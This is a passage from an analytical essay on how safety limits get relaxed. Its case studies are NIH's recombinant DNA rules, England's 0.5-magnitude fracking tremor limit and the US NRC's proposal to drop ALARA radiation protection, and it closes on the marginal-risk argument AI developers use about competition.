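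The 1976 rules required a P4 laboratory for this experiment. Opponents sued to stop the experiment in May 1977, but a federal court ruled for the government in March 1978. The team published its main results in March 1979, two months after the first relaxed guidelines took effect, so the published results could support only the later changes.

Supporters of looser rules concluded that polyoma DNA inside a bacterium was much safer than polyoma virus, which scientists already handled routinely. Critics replied that the two-copy results showed a new way for a virus to reach an animal. They also cited Stuart Levy's finding that weakened strains of *E. coli* survived in people at higher levels than expected. The mouse experiments support the comparison with the natural virus, and they are better evidence than a record of past success because they could have come out the other way. But they tested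 only one virus in one species of bacterium, so they could not show what would happen if, for instance, a gut bacterium began making a hormone.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot describe the main revisions.

| Took effect | What NIH changed | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for experiments in general, and exemption for those with the least potential hazard | The Falmouth consensus; expert meetings on viruses and plant diseases |
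| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many researchers had to notify only a local committee | The evidence on K-12, now including the polyoma results |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for additional host cells, and further changes to notification | Risk-assessment studies, the subject of an NIH workshop that April |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | A request from representatives of local biosafety committees |

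K-12 was the host in about 80 per cent of studies, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the research from the rules. NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess the risks until April 1979, nearly five years after Berg's committee asked for one and three months after the first relaxation.

### An overestimated risk or a narrowed question

Talbot, an NIH official, concluded in 1983 that scientists had at first overestimated the hazards. By then thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. Several signatories of the 1974 letter had changed their minds much earlier, and used their new view to argue against bills in Congress that would have regulated the research.

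The safety record was much weaker when the first relaxation was under discussion. Supporters could then cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. By the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 safe flights, 250 harmless studies are compatible with harm in as many as 1.2 per cent of such studies. A million harmless clones would lower that limit to about three in a million, if the clones are comparable and somebody would have noticed the harm. A slow effect such as cancer might go unnoticed for years. Early supporters of loosening the rules therefore had to rely mainly on what biologists knew about K-12. Fredrickson himself warned against judging Asilomar by the hazards that later failed to appear.

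In *Molecular Politics* (1994), a more critical history, Susan Wright argues that scientists settled the controversy by narrowing the question. In 1974 they had worried about several dangers, including harm to laboratory workers and the transfer of new genes from K-12 to hardier bacteria. At a series of expert meetings beginning in Bethesda in 1976, attention shifted to whether K-12 itself could start an epidemic. One participant at Bethesda suggested that a convincing answer to that question would dispel much of the public concern. Wright attributes the shift partly to the threat of legislation and partly to competition, since companies wanted to sell products and no country wanted stricter rules for its laboratories than its rivals had.

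Other records fit parts of this account. Singer noted that the British guidelines of 1976 did not specifically prohibit any experiment, so an American scientist could watch a foreign competitor attempt work that NIH had banned. Fredrickson met drug companies while completing the first revision, though he also met environmentalists. The clearest commercial pressure concerned large cultures. The Asilomar statement had deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the product might be harmful, and called for research on infectivity before any large-scale use. The 1978 guidelines required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above that volume. Companies voluntarily asked NIH for permission to exceed it, and NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

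Competition explains why people wanted the rules relaxed, but the evidence that K-12 fails to settle in the gut holds whatever their motives were. Wright's point about the narrowed question is harder to answer, because the Falmouth consensus concerned only one strain. Even for that strain, the chance of passing genes to wild bacteria was a separate issue. Singer had reported in 1977 that such transfers appeared to be very rare with the approved plasmids, but conceded that some relevant information was missing.

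### Revision or drift?

The new evidence makes a good case for relaxing the rules on K-12, but a weaker one for other hosts. NIH had information about the danger itself, as its 1976 guidelines required, and the polyoma results later added to it. The Falmouth findings could not justify looser rules for other hosts, which needed evidence of their own.

The redrafting began five months before the Falmouth conference, when the rules were already holding up experiments, which makes it look less like a response to evidence. But nobody rushed the first revision, which took two years. Fredrickson describes the guidelines as practically frozen in the meantime.

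NIH was more open about changing its rules than NASA was about the O-rings. In July 1978 it published the proposed changes with its reasons, including why it had rejected some suggestions. It mailed them to more than 2,500 people, received 170 replies and held a public hearing. The 1978 guidelines required public notice and an open meeting for every later change.

Lack of independence was the weakest point of the oversight at the start. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that NIH both funded the research and regulated it. Rowe also sat on the committee that advised NIH on the rules. The 1978 revision expanded that committee, which had been mostly scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.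 It also moved the power to appoint them from the NIH director to the cabinet secretary above him. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board from outside science had already reviewed the research. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research be allowed under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions.

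Relaxing the rules for E. coli K-12 is therefore a good example of a justified revision, even though many of the people who wanted it stood to gain. It is less useful as a model for the large-scale approvals, where commercial interest was strongest and the Asilomar statement had called for more knowledge first.

The committee also turned down one proposal to relax the rules further. In April 1981 it considered a plan from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. By then companies were developing products, and the Supreme Court had ruled that they could patent engineered organisms. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and to require advance review of certain experiments.

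## Fracking in England: an earthquake limit that was not raised

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts gas from shale, a rock so dense that gas hardly flows through it. An operator drills a well and pumps in fluid at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. If the fluid reaches a fault, the fault can slip and cause an earthquake. From December 2012, fracking companies in England had to stop pumping after a tremor of magnitude 0.5, which is too weak for people to feel. The scientists who proposed that limit expected to adjust it with experience, much as NIH did with its rules for recombinant DNA. Operators later campaigned for a higher limit, and ministers wanted one in 2022, but it stayed at 0.5.

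### Where the figure came from

In spring 2011 the energy company Cuadrilla fracked Britain's first shale gas well, at Preese Hall near Blackpool in north-west England. Instruments recorded 50 earthquakes. The two largest were of magnitude 2.3, on 1 April, and 1.5, on 27 May. Cuadrilla suspended work and hired consultants, who concluded that fluid had entered a fault and that further earthquakes were very unlikely. They proposed a "traffic light" system, in which the operator would monitor tremors as they happened and stop pumping at a set magnitude.

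The consultants worked out the stop level backwards from the damage they wanted to avoid. Using a German standard for vibration in buildings, they put the smallest damaging earthquake at magnitude 2.6. They allowed for tremors to grow by up to 0.9 after pumping stopped, which left a limit of 1.7.

The government asked three specialists to review this work. Green, Styles and Baptie (2012), in *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, pointed out that a limit of 1.7 would have required no action before the 2.3 earthquake, because the largest tremor until then had measured 1.4. They rejected the claim that more earthquakes were unlikely, because nobody had identified the fault that slipped and there could be many like it in the area. They recommended a limit of 0.5 "at least for the next few operations", to reduce the chance that residents would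 feel a tremor and to leave a wider margin against damage. They did not think a 0.5 tremor was itself dangerous, and they thought structural damage was unlikely even at about 3.0, the largest size they expected.

Ed Davey, then the energy secretary, adopted the figure in December 2012. In a statement quoted in *Fracking* (Hickman, 2012), he called 0.5 "appropriately precautionary" and acknowledged complaints that it was too cautious. *Fracking UK shale* (2014), an official guide, lists other new controls, including duties to avoid fracking near faults and to inject as little fluid as necessary.

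The magnitude scale makes the gap between the rival figures look smaller than it is. An increase of one unit means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy.

| Magnitude | What it refers to | Ground motion compared with 0.5 | Energy compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The English stop level | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7 | The stop level that Cuadrilla's consultants proposed | 16 times | 63 times |
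| 2.3 | The largest earthquake at Preese Hall | 63 times | 500 times |
| 2.6 | The consultants' estimate of the smallest damaging earthquake | 126 times | 1,400 times |
| 2.9 | The largest earthquake at Preston New Road, in August 2019 | 250 times | 4,000 times |
| 4.0 | The stop level around Fox Creek in Alberta, Canada | 3,200 times | 180,000 times |

### The operators' case

Cuadrilla began fracking at a new site, Preston New Road, in October 2018. *Fracking at UK's only active site halted by largest earth tremor* (Ranson, 2019) reports that the company had to pause several times that autumn. The largest tremor of 2018 had a magnitude of 1.5. In February 2019 Cuadrilla said that the limit had kept it from fracturing most of the well as planned, and asked for a review. Ineos, a chemicals company with many shale licences, called the limit absurd. Natascha Engel, the government's commissioner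 for shale gas, resigned that April and said that the rule amounted to a ban.

Their main argument was that tremors of this size do no harm. Power Technology's *Cuadrilla pauses fracking at Lancashire site after earth tremor* reports that Cuadrilla compared the ground motion from a later tremor, of magnitude 1.55, to dropping a bag of shopping. Pauline Latham, a Conservative MP, cited a British Geological Survey (BGS) count of 166 natural earthquakes of magnitude 2.9 or below in an average year, most of which nobody notices. That comparison slightly favours fracking, because natural earthquakes are spread across the country and many are deep, whereas residents near a fracking site could expect repeated shallow ones.

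Nearly 50 earth scientists agreed that the limit was too strict and signed a letter to The Times in February 2019 asking for a review. Westaway and Younger, in *Quantification of potential macroseismic effects of the induced seismicity*, had already suggested regulating fracking like quarry blasting, by how much the ground shakes at people's homes. They calculated that shaking from even a magnitude 3 earthquake 2.5 kilometres deep would probably stay within the daytime limit for quarries, and proposed compensation for the rare case of cracked plaster.

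Operators could also cite looser limits abroad, but these were poor evidence that England could safely relax its own. The Oil and Gas Authority (OGA), which regulated fracking in England, described the British thresholds as the most precautionary of any jurisdiction, and it also found that the largest earthquakes in its review, those above magnitude 4, had happened where there was no traffic light system, where operators had not followed one, or where the thresholds were too high to be effective.

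The comparisons with shopping and quarries also leave out the purpose of the 0.5 limit, which was to make operators stop before later tremors became much larger. In *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (2021), the seismologists James Verdon and Julian Bommer used fracking records from several countries to examine how quickly tremors grow. In most cases the jump from one tremor to the next largest was less than two magnitude units, so they concluded that a stop level might need to be as much as two units below the earthquake it was meant to prevent. Subtracting two from the consultants' damage estimate of 2.6 gives 0.6, close to the English limit. So 0.5 was not arbitrary, though people willing to accept some cracked plaster in return for gas could reasonably choose a higher figure.

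The operators' best argument was that the limit prevented a fair test, because if an operator has to stop whenever the ground moves slightly, nobody finds out whether fracking at full scale would be safe. The 2012 reviewers had said the limit could change "in the light of developing experience", but the limit restricted how much experience anyone could gain. The government did not agree to a review of the limit, but in February 2019 the OGA commissioned four studies of the 2018 tremors. It then let Cuadrilla frack a second well under the same rule.

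### The tremor of August 2019

Fracking of the second well began on 15 August. On 21 August, after the day's pumping had finished, a magnitude 1.55 tremor halted operations for 18 hours. Ken Cronin, head of the industry's trade body, said in UK Onshore Oil and Gas' *Statement on the micro-seismic events in Lancashire yesterday* (2019) that the operator had followed the traffic light system. A tremor of 2.1 followed late on 24 August. Some people felt it, and Cuadrilla's *Statement on Saturday's micro-seismicity* (2019) described minor ground movements of that level as "to be expected". At 8:30 am on 26 August, nearly three days after the last pumping, an earthquake of 2.9 shook the area.

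NASA's engineers had also come to expect damage that their original standard did not allow. At Preston New Road, however, Cuadrilla's expectations did not affect whether it could continue. The OGA suspended fracking while it considered whether the company's plan was still adequate.

The earthquake was evidence about the danger, and it counted against raising the limit. It exceeded the consultants' damage estimate and came close to the reviewers' maximum of about 3.0. Ministers told Parliament that it was below the level at which they would expect significant damage, but "clearly unacceptable" to local communities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 4th November 2019* (2019). They also said that Cuadrilla had rated an event of this size highly unlikely in its own plan. A limit of 1.7 would have failed here, as it would have at Preese Hall, because no tremor exceeded it until after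 the last pumping.

But the limit of 0.5 had not prevented the earthquake either. Stopping the pumping does not quickly undo the effect of the fluid already underground. The episode therefore weakens the claim that the limit was needlessly strict, but it does not show that the limit was strict enough.

The Oil and Gas Authority (OGA)'s *Onshore update November 2019* (2019) announced the four studies of the 2018 tremors on 2 November. Power Technology's *UK Government imposes moratorium on fracking* reported that the OGA had concluded that nobody could predict the probability or magnitude of tremors at the site. The government immediately imposed a moratorium in England. In the UK Government's *Government ends support for fracking*, Andrea Leadsom, the business and energy secretary, said the government could not rule out "future unacceptable impacts on the local community".

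Politics may have influenced the timing, because a general election was less than six weeks away and fracking was unpopular where companies wanted to do it. But ministers could also point to a new earthquake and new studies to justify the ban. More studies a year later did not change the government's position. Drill or Drop?'s *Fracking earthquakes are unpredictable and some will damage buildings* (2020) reported that the government would keep the ban unless someone provided "compelling new scientific evidence".

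That condition made a fair test even harder, because the ban blocked the most direct way for companies to gather such evidence in England. They could still use results from other countries or better forecasting methods, but neither would fully show how the faults under Lancashire would behave.

### Five weeks in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up gas prices and made domestic supply a political priority. In April the government asked the BGS whether the science of fracking earthquakes had advanced. Liz Truss became prime minister in September, promising to allow fracking where local people supported it. On 22 September her business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, lifted the moratorium.

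The government published the BGS review on the same day. The review found that forecasting large earthquakes remained a scientific challenge, so it did not provide the compelling evidence that ministers had previously demanded. Rees-Mogg instead argued that, given the need for secure energy, "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" appeared to be in the national interest. He told MPs that the government would look again at the 0.5 limit, and argued that only more drilling could provide better data.

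If ministers had raised the limit on those grounds, it would have been threshold drift, because the price and security of gas had changed, not the evidence on earthquakes. Rees-Mogg at least announced openly that the government was willing to accept more risk, so opponents could argue about whether the gas was worth it. NASA's managers, in contrast, had kept describing the joint as safe while they accepted more damage.

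Fracking was also unlikely to provide the security ministers wanted. Chris Cornelius, a geologist who founded Cuadrilla, said that week that he did not expect fracking to be practical in Britain at any meaningful scale. Many Conservative MPs objected too, because their 2019 manifesto had promised not to support fracking unless science showed categorically that it could be done safely. On 19 October the government defeated a Labour attempt to force a ban, in a chaotic vote that many Conservatives did not take part in. Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on 26 October, before any company had resumed fracking or ministers had changed the limit.

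### What the ban covers in 2026

The moratorium is a government policy that is not set in law. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* warns that a future government could easily reverse it, and that Reform UK wants to resume drilling. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised a permanent ban, and introduced an Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. Holder's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) described the Bill as aiming to "permanently block fracking". Ministers say it will do this by ending new licences for oil and gas exploration, including any that companies could use to frack for shale gas.

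The remaining dispute is about what counts as fracking. The moratorium applies only to operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a stage or 10,000 in total. According to *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026), companies are seeking permission for smaller operations at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. In a parliamentary debate in September, Alison Hume, the Labour MP whose constituency includes one of the sites, argued that small-scale fracking carries the same risks as large-scale operations. The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, later told MPs that there was no clear evidence that the smaller operations cause tremors people can feel.

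McCluskey has some scientific support. Green and colleagues noted that the number of earthquakes above a given size rises roughly in proportion to the volume of fluid, but that gives no reason to treat 1,000 cubic metres as a safe dividing line. Cuadrilla's plan at Preston New Road allowed no more than 765 cubic metres per stage, so the operation counted as fracking only because of its planned total. Parliament wrote the definition in 2015, before the moratorium existed, so this gap is not a case of drift. But it does mean that the strictest rule depends on fluid volume rather than on the tremors that prompted it.

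### Why the limit held

The limit was not raised partly because it was a number, so neither Cuadrilla nor the regulator could reinterpret a 2.9 earthquake as acceptable. The BGS also published the measurements, so residents could check them. *PNR tremor tracker 2019* (Drill or Drop?, 2019) used them to count 134 tremors linked to the second well. At NASA, by contrast, even the top two levels of shuttle management had not known about the launch constraint on the booster joints.

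The OGA, which enforced the limit, also did no drilling. The industry paid for much of the OGA's work through a levy, but its staff did not lose a contract or miss a deadline when fracking stopped. Cuadrilla could not waive the rule for itself the way Mulloy had for six shuttle flights in a row.

These features were still in place in September 2022, but they did not stop ministers from lifting the moratorium and planning to revisit the limit, which the government had set and could change. The change came from the Truss government, which saw domestic gas as a necessity and so gave less weight to leaving it in the ground. The limit survived partly because that government fell after seven weeks.

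England also had little to lose by giving up fracking. It had one active shale site in 2019 and no commercial production, so no households or power stations depended on the gas. Companies had spent more than £200 million on British shale, according to the Reform MP Richard Tice, but most of the industry they hoped for did not yet exist. If shale had been heating millions of homes by 2022, the same earthquake limit would have been much harder to defend.

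## Radiation limits and the push to build reactors in the United States

The United States is loosening its radiation rules but keeping its main dose limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and other uses of radioactive material, limits workers to 50 millisieverts a year and members of the public to 1. For decades it has also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. In May 2025 President Trump told the NRC to reconsider this requirement. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is overseeing a programme of experimental reactors, dropped ALARA in January 2026, and the NRC proposed doing the same in July.

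The US government has made it a national goal to greatly expand the country's nuclear industry, partly to power artificial intelligence, whereas England had almost no shale industry to lose.

### Why operators had to go below the limit

ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If LNT is right, an operator that meets the legal limit still exposes people to some risk and should reduce their doses further where the cost is reasonable.

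The NRC's worked examples use the same estimate as British regulators, an added 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert.

- One year at the public limit of 1 millisievert adds 0.001 × 5 per cent, which is 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000.
- One year at the workers' limit of 50 millisieverts adds 0.05 × 5 per cent, which is 0.25 per cent, or 1 in 400.

In its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the limit for the public would add 0.35 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. That increase is small compared with the existing risk for Americans, which is about 20 per cent.

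The workers' figure is harder to dismiss because it exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest risk that Britain's HSE thinks a worker should bear. Since the early 1990s, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, has recommended an average dose of no more than 20 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000. The NRC declined to adopt that limit in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work towards a lower limit.

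American workers have been much safer than their limit implies. The NRC writes that they "rarely approach even small fractions" of the limits, and credits precautions that operators generally based on ALARA. As in Britain, most of the protection came from the open-ended duty to reduce doses, so removing that duty could matter more than changing the limits.

### What studies of low doses can detect

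Large doses of radiation cause cancer. The risk from doses below roughly 100 millisieverts is disputed, because the predicted increase is small and hard to detect when cancer is already common.

Suppose that 10,000 people each receive 50 millisieverts of radiation. About 2,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 40 in either direction. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts 25 extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance variation. Among 300,000 people receiving the same dose, it predicts 750 extra deaths against chance variation of about 220, so a study of that size would have a good chance of detecting them. If those 300,000 people had each received only 1 millisievert, the model would predict 15 extra deaths, which would again be too few to detect.

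The principal study of nuclear workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), is about that large. It pooled the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. David Richardson and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2023 that 28,089 of them had died of solid cancers (cancers other than blood cancers). The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. One gray is about one sievert for the gamma rays that most nuclear workers receive, so a dose of 50 millisieverts would raise the death rate by about 2.6 per cent. For someone with a 20 per cent lifetime risk of dying from these cancers, that adds a risk of roughly 1 in 190, about twice the risk in the worked example.

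When Richardson's team looked only at doses up to 100 milligrays, the estimated effect per unit of dose roughly doubled, although it became less certain. If low doses were harmless, the estimate should have shrunk. The team had no smoking histories for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the estimate only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain the result.

Critics of LNT reply that the body repairs damaged DNA. In *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, Devanney calls the model "biological nonsense" for this reason and argues that it overstates the harm from a reactor accident by many orders of magnitude. At an NRC meeting in July 2025, Craig Little of the Health Physics Society pointed out that current standards are based on people who received very high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Critics can also cite a 2009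 study of about 70,000 residents of Kerala, India, where the sand is naturally radioactive. It found no rise in cancer with dose.

These replies weaken the case that risk rises in a perfectly straight line with dose more than the case that low doses do some harm. Nuclear workers receive their doses over years, which gives their cells time for repair, and INWORKS still found more cancer among those with higher doses. The Kerala study's margin of error was wide enough to overlap with the INWORKS estimate. But INWORKS cannot show what happens at 1 millisievert, because a line that fits the data up to 100 millisieverts could still flatten out near zero.

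The NRC reached much the same view. It acknowledged that repair and other cell responses complicate the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, and that the model's margin of error at very low doses includes the possibility of no effect. But it found "insufficient evidence to refute" LNT and no scientific consensus on a safe threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

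### From the president's order to the NRC's proposal

Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* on 23 May 2025. Its opening section presented nuclear energy as a way to power "cutting-edge, energy-intensive industries such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing". The order set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It also asserted that safety models without a threshold "lack sound scientific basis". It directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard (ALARA), and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary.

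In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. It rejected them in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for that theory. It also rejected the complaint that keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" was too expensive, because the rule required only reasonable efforts.

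In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the linear no-threshold model (LNT), again declining to set a dose below which radiation is assumed not to cause cancer. But it proposed to remove from its regulations the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", taking set precautions at set doses. For example, workers who might receive more than 1 millisievert a year would need training, and those who might receive more than 5 would need individual monitoring. The NRC already requires both. The proposal would also loosen several other rules.

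| Rule | Now | Under the NRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for workers | 50 millisieverts | No change |
| Annual limit for the public | 1 millisievert | No change |
| Duty below the limits | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Take set precautions at set doses |
| Workers who exceed 50 in a year | Up to 100, in exceptional cases and with a lifetime cap on the extra dose | Also up to 100 by a simpler route, if the five-year total stays within 250 |
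| Higher public limits by special permission | Up to 5 millisieverts | No fixed maximum; the NRC would judge each request |
| Airborne releases from sites other than power reactors | A level of 0.1 millisieverts a year to a member of the public | Operators may use 0.25 |

How much protection the graded approach would provide depends largely on guidance that the NRC has yet to finish. The NRC plans to let operators skip a further precaution if it costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is 10 millisieverts of dose, received by one person or shared among several. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, avoiding 2,000 person-rem prevents one death, so the cutoff is about $10 million per death prevented. The NRC would still be using the linear model to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Operators would not have to do this calculation for members of the public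 when the expected dose is below 0.25 millisieverts a year.

The NRC announced the proposal on 1 July and published it on 15 July. The deadline for comments is 31 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The NRC also held a public meeting and must answer "significant, relevant comments" when it issues the final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. A July timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports nuclear power, lists 31 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

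### The rules that DOE rewrote in private

DOE had moved earlier and with much less scrutiny. Trump wanted at least three experimental reactors running by 4 July 2026, and DOE was responsible for authorising them. Over the autumn and winter of 2025, it rewrote its internal orders on reactor safety systems, security and environmental protection. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that DOE shared the new orders with the ten companies in the reactor programme, while the public did not know the orders existed.

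NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) made the changes public on 28 January 2026. Its reporter had obtained the documents and found that the new rules omitted ALARA. Christian Natoni, a DOE official, had told a meeting that the aim was a "streamlined set of requirements to support this reactor authorization activity". Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the nuclear industry, objected to both the secrecy and the content of the rules. In a statement the same day, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), he said that DOE had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion.

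DOE put the orders online in February, after NPR requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. A spokesperson told NPR that the department had modernised its process "while maintaining safety and security standards". But DOE was already using the orders by then, so outsiders could read them only when it was too late to influence them.

DOE also removed ALARA from its wider radiation protection framework that January. According to the law firm Pillsbury, DOE adopted no direct replacement and cited "economic and operational burdens" among its reasons.

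DOE's choices may now affect commercial reactors too. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets companies use an earlier authorisation from DOE or the Department of War to support a commercial licence application. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC has completed under Trump's order. The NRC says it will still judge the safety of each commercial project independently. How much the rule weakens protection will depend on how closely NRC staff re-examine work that DOE approved under the shorter orders.

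### Reasons about power and reasons about harm

Officials have openly said they want reactors quickly. The NRC wrote that competition in technologies such as artificial intelligence, combined with the national energy emergency Trump had declared, required "urgent action". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, also links the change to rising demand for electricity from data centres. In his essay *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, insisted that "the bar for safety is not being lowered" and wrote that a strong regulator "should not be an impediment to responsible nuclear deployment".

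The NRC cites the energy emergency even when arguing for particular safety changes. In 1991 it stopped allowing new applicants to seek higher limits on public radiation exposure. It now argues that this restriction is unnecessary for safety and conflicts with the aim of enabling nuclear power, "particularly in light of the declared energy emergency". An emergency may be a good reason to accept more risk, but it does not change how harmful radiation is.

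The NRC gave more evidence about harm when it proposed the higher level for releases. By its calculation, a person who received 0.1 millisieverts a year for 70 years would have an added risk of about 1 in 2,900. At 0.25 millisieverts the risk would be about 1 in 1,100, which is still small compared with the ordinary risk of dying of cancer. But the NRC also cited studies of 412 sites, none of which exceeded the existing level and most of which were below a tenth of it. Sites therefore seem able to meet the existing level, so the studies are a weak argument for raising it.

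Evidence of greater danger had less effect. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which Congress chartered to advise on the subject, has recommended cutting the annual limit for the lens of the eye from 150 millisieverts to 50, because cataracts may form at lower doses than scientists had believed. The NRC called these findings preliminary and kept the limit at 150, though it barred operators from using the new, simpler process for exceeding it.

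The NRC also turned down some requests to go further. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, suggested raising the public limit, in part to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC left the general limit at 1 millisievert.

### The case that ALARA had become too strict

The NRC's best argument is that, in practice, ALARA's "reasonably achievable" gradually came to mean that operators were expected to take any available step, however little it reduced the dose. Some operators spend far more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem, and the amount varies widely between companies. If the NRC is right, the rule became stricter than intended, and a clear cost test would restore its original purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, though on the opposing side, acknowledges that "reasonably achievable"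 has no legal definition and that regulated institutions often interpret it for themselves.

This is a good argument for defining the term but a weaker one for abolishing the duty, because the NRC could have kept ALARA and written the cost test into it. The NRC considered issuing a clarification but decided it would not produce lasting change.

The expected savings are also modest for an industry that builds reactors costing billions of dollars. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry about $9.5 million a year, though it could not quantify every benefit. At the dollar value the NRC assigns to radiation exposure, an extra 1,800 person-rem a year (1 millisievert more for each of 18,000 workers) would cancel that saving. The NRC expects no such rise, because existing operators may keep their current programmes. But the order was meant to help companies designing new reactors,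 which have no existing programme to keep.

Judged by the evidence, dropping ALARA looks like threshold drift. NIH relaxed its rules for recombinant DNA after experts concluded that its standard laboratory bacterium was harmless, whereas the NRC is relaxing ALARA after reaffirming the model behind it. The main changes between the NRC's refusal in 2021 and its proposal in 2026 were in the president's policy and the demand for power.

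The timing is most suspicious at DOE, which rewrote its orders for reactors that were already under way and had a deadline. The NRC's dose limits were not going to block any reactors, but the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) applied to every new design, and the executive order called for many new designs.

The two agencies differ most in openness. The NRC published its reasons, including findings that undercut the president's claims about the science, and invited objections. DOE did neither before it began using the new orders. Some supporters of nuclear power share the concern about process. Greenwald (2026), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had argued that any change should rest on the best available science and come through a process that keeps public trust.

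Neither agency was well placed to judge the case independently. DOE was both running the reactor programme and deciding whether its reactors were safe enough. The NRC has no reactors of its own, but it was responding to an order in which Trump had already declared the science unsound and set a target for construction. The NRC told state radiation officials in a letter of 26 February 2026 that another of Trump's orders had brought its rule-making under the review process for executive agencies, which changed how and when it could consult state officials.

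The NRC can still refuse a licence for a particular reactor, but the wider expansion is settled policy, and the NRC now describes supporting it as part of its job.

If doses rise once ALARA is gone, the records that companies send to the NRC should show the increase. The proposal would make those records less complete by setting a threshold for reporting workers' monitored doses. It would also replace the current criteria for reporting unplanned overexposures with an assessment over five years.

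## The argument that others will build it anyway

The NRC cited competition in artificial intelligence as one reason to hurry its new radiation rules. AI developers also point to competition when they decide how much risk to accept from their own models. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it a calculated bet. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. According to SmarterX, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a July 2026 newspaper article that the defining question about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is who gets to use it, not whether it arrives.

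A developer could believe all this and still keep strict limits. To justify loosening one, it needs a longer argument:

1. The technology will arrive whether or not this developer builds it.
2. The developer should therefore compare releasing its model with a world in which a rival releases a similar one.
3. The developer is responsible only for the risk it adds to that world, which is its marginal risk.
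4. If it adds little, it may go ahead even when the absolute risk, the total from everyone's models, is above a fixed limit.

Whether the technology will arrive anyway and how much risk one developer adds are questions of fact. The choice of comparison is partly factual, because it requires a realistic picture of what rivals would do, and partly ethical, because the developer is judging its own conduct by theirs. The claims that a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds and that a small addition excuses exceeding a fixed limit are entirely ethical, though people who live with the danger face the same total risk whether it comes from one company or five.

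### Five developers and one limit

Suppose that five developers each release a model with a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing severe harm, and that these chances are independent. Each developer is within its own marginal limit of 0.25 per cent. But the chance that at least one of the models causes severe harm is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1.0 per cent a year, which is twice an absolute limit of 0.5 per cent. Over ten years the chance would be about 9.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent at the absolute limit.

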